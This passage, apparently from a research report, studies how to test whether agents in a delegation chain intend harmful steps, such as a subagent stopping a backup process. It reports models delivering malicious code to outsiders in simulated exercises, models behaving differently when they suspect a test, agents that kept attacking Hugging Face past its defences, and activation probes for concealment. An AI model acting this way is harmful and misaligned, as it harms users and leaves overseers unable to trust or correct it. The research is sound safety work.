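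Results in the 100 simulated exercises varied widely by model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and Opus 5 in 1 per cent. But models can behave differently when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which may have made it more willing to attack. Newer Anthropic models often suspected an alignment test, which may have made them less willing. Agents may also notice when a team reruns the backup case on a copied server, so the team should check the transcripts for signs of this.

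Researchers have tried parts of the protocol on systems that delegate:

| Change | Closest test with several agents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Make the step unnecessary | Who&When Pro changes one step in a run and checks whether the outcome changes | The change inserts an error and does not remove an agent's reason to act |
| Block the step | The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept trying when its defences stopped them | Nobody controlled the conditions, and the agents had no ordinary orchestrator |
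| Tell an agent beforehand | Sun and colleagues restored the restriction in a handover, and forbidden actions fell to zero | They informed the executor, not the orchestrator |
| Replace the subagent | Liu and colleagues sent the same scenarios to four executors, three of them behind the same planner | The requests were harmful from the start, and the executors had no tools |

Ward and colleagues' experiment is still the closest to a test of intention itself by making a step unnecessary, but it used GPT-4 working alone. None of these studies applied all four changes to one delegation chain. Existing methods would suffice, but the test would be expensive, since even 50 runs of each change and 50 unchanged runs would mean running the whole system 250 times.

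### Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in them that correspond to a concept, and so detect concepts that never appear in the model's written output. The most relevant result of 2026 is probably Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview had internal representations of rule violation and concealment during unwanted actions.

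In the backup case, we would look for a representation of backups at two moments. If the representation is active in the subagent just before it stops the process, the subagent probably saw more than an unfamiliar process. If it is active in the orchestrator while it writes "free 200 GB", the orchestrator may have foreseen the step it left out. The second finding would be especially valuable because the orchestrator's transcript may not show that foresight.

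Such a representation would still be stronger evidence of knowledge than of intent. The orchestrator might represent the backups because its goal is for the subagent to leave them alone. Researchers could test whether the representation affected the plan by suppressing it and rerunning the task. If the orchestrator then became less likely to pick the subagent that stops services, the representation had contributed to its choice.

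The detector also needs testing on cases where the concept is present without the intention. *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, suggests such controls for deception. Researchers can tell a model to be sarcastic, to speak as a medieval peasant, or to play a game in which the goal is to give wrong answers. The model then makes false statements without trying to fool anyone, so a detector that reacts to them is detecting falsehood rather than deceit. A similar control for the backup case would have a subagent read about backups and then stop a games server. If the detector reacts just as strongly, its reaction shows only that the subagent had read about backups.

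Investigators may also be able to use the activations of the models that read the transcripts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution* examines whether models that fail to name the responsible step still represent it internally. If they do, investigators could find the step more reliably than the models' answers suggest, but the reading models' activations would add nothing new about what the orchestrator or the subagent intended.
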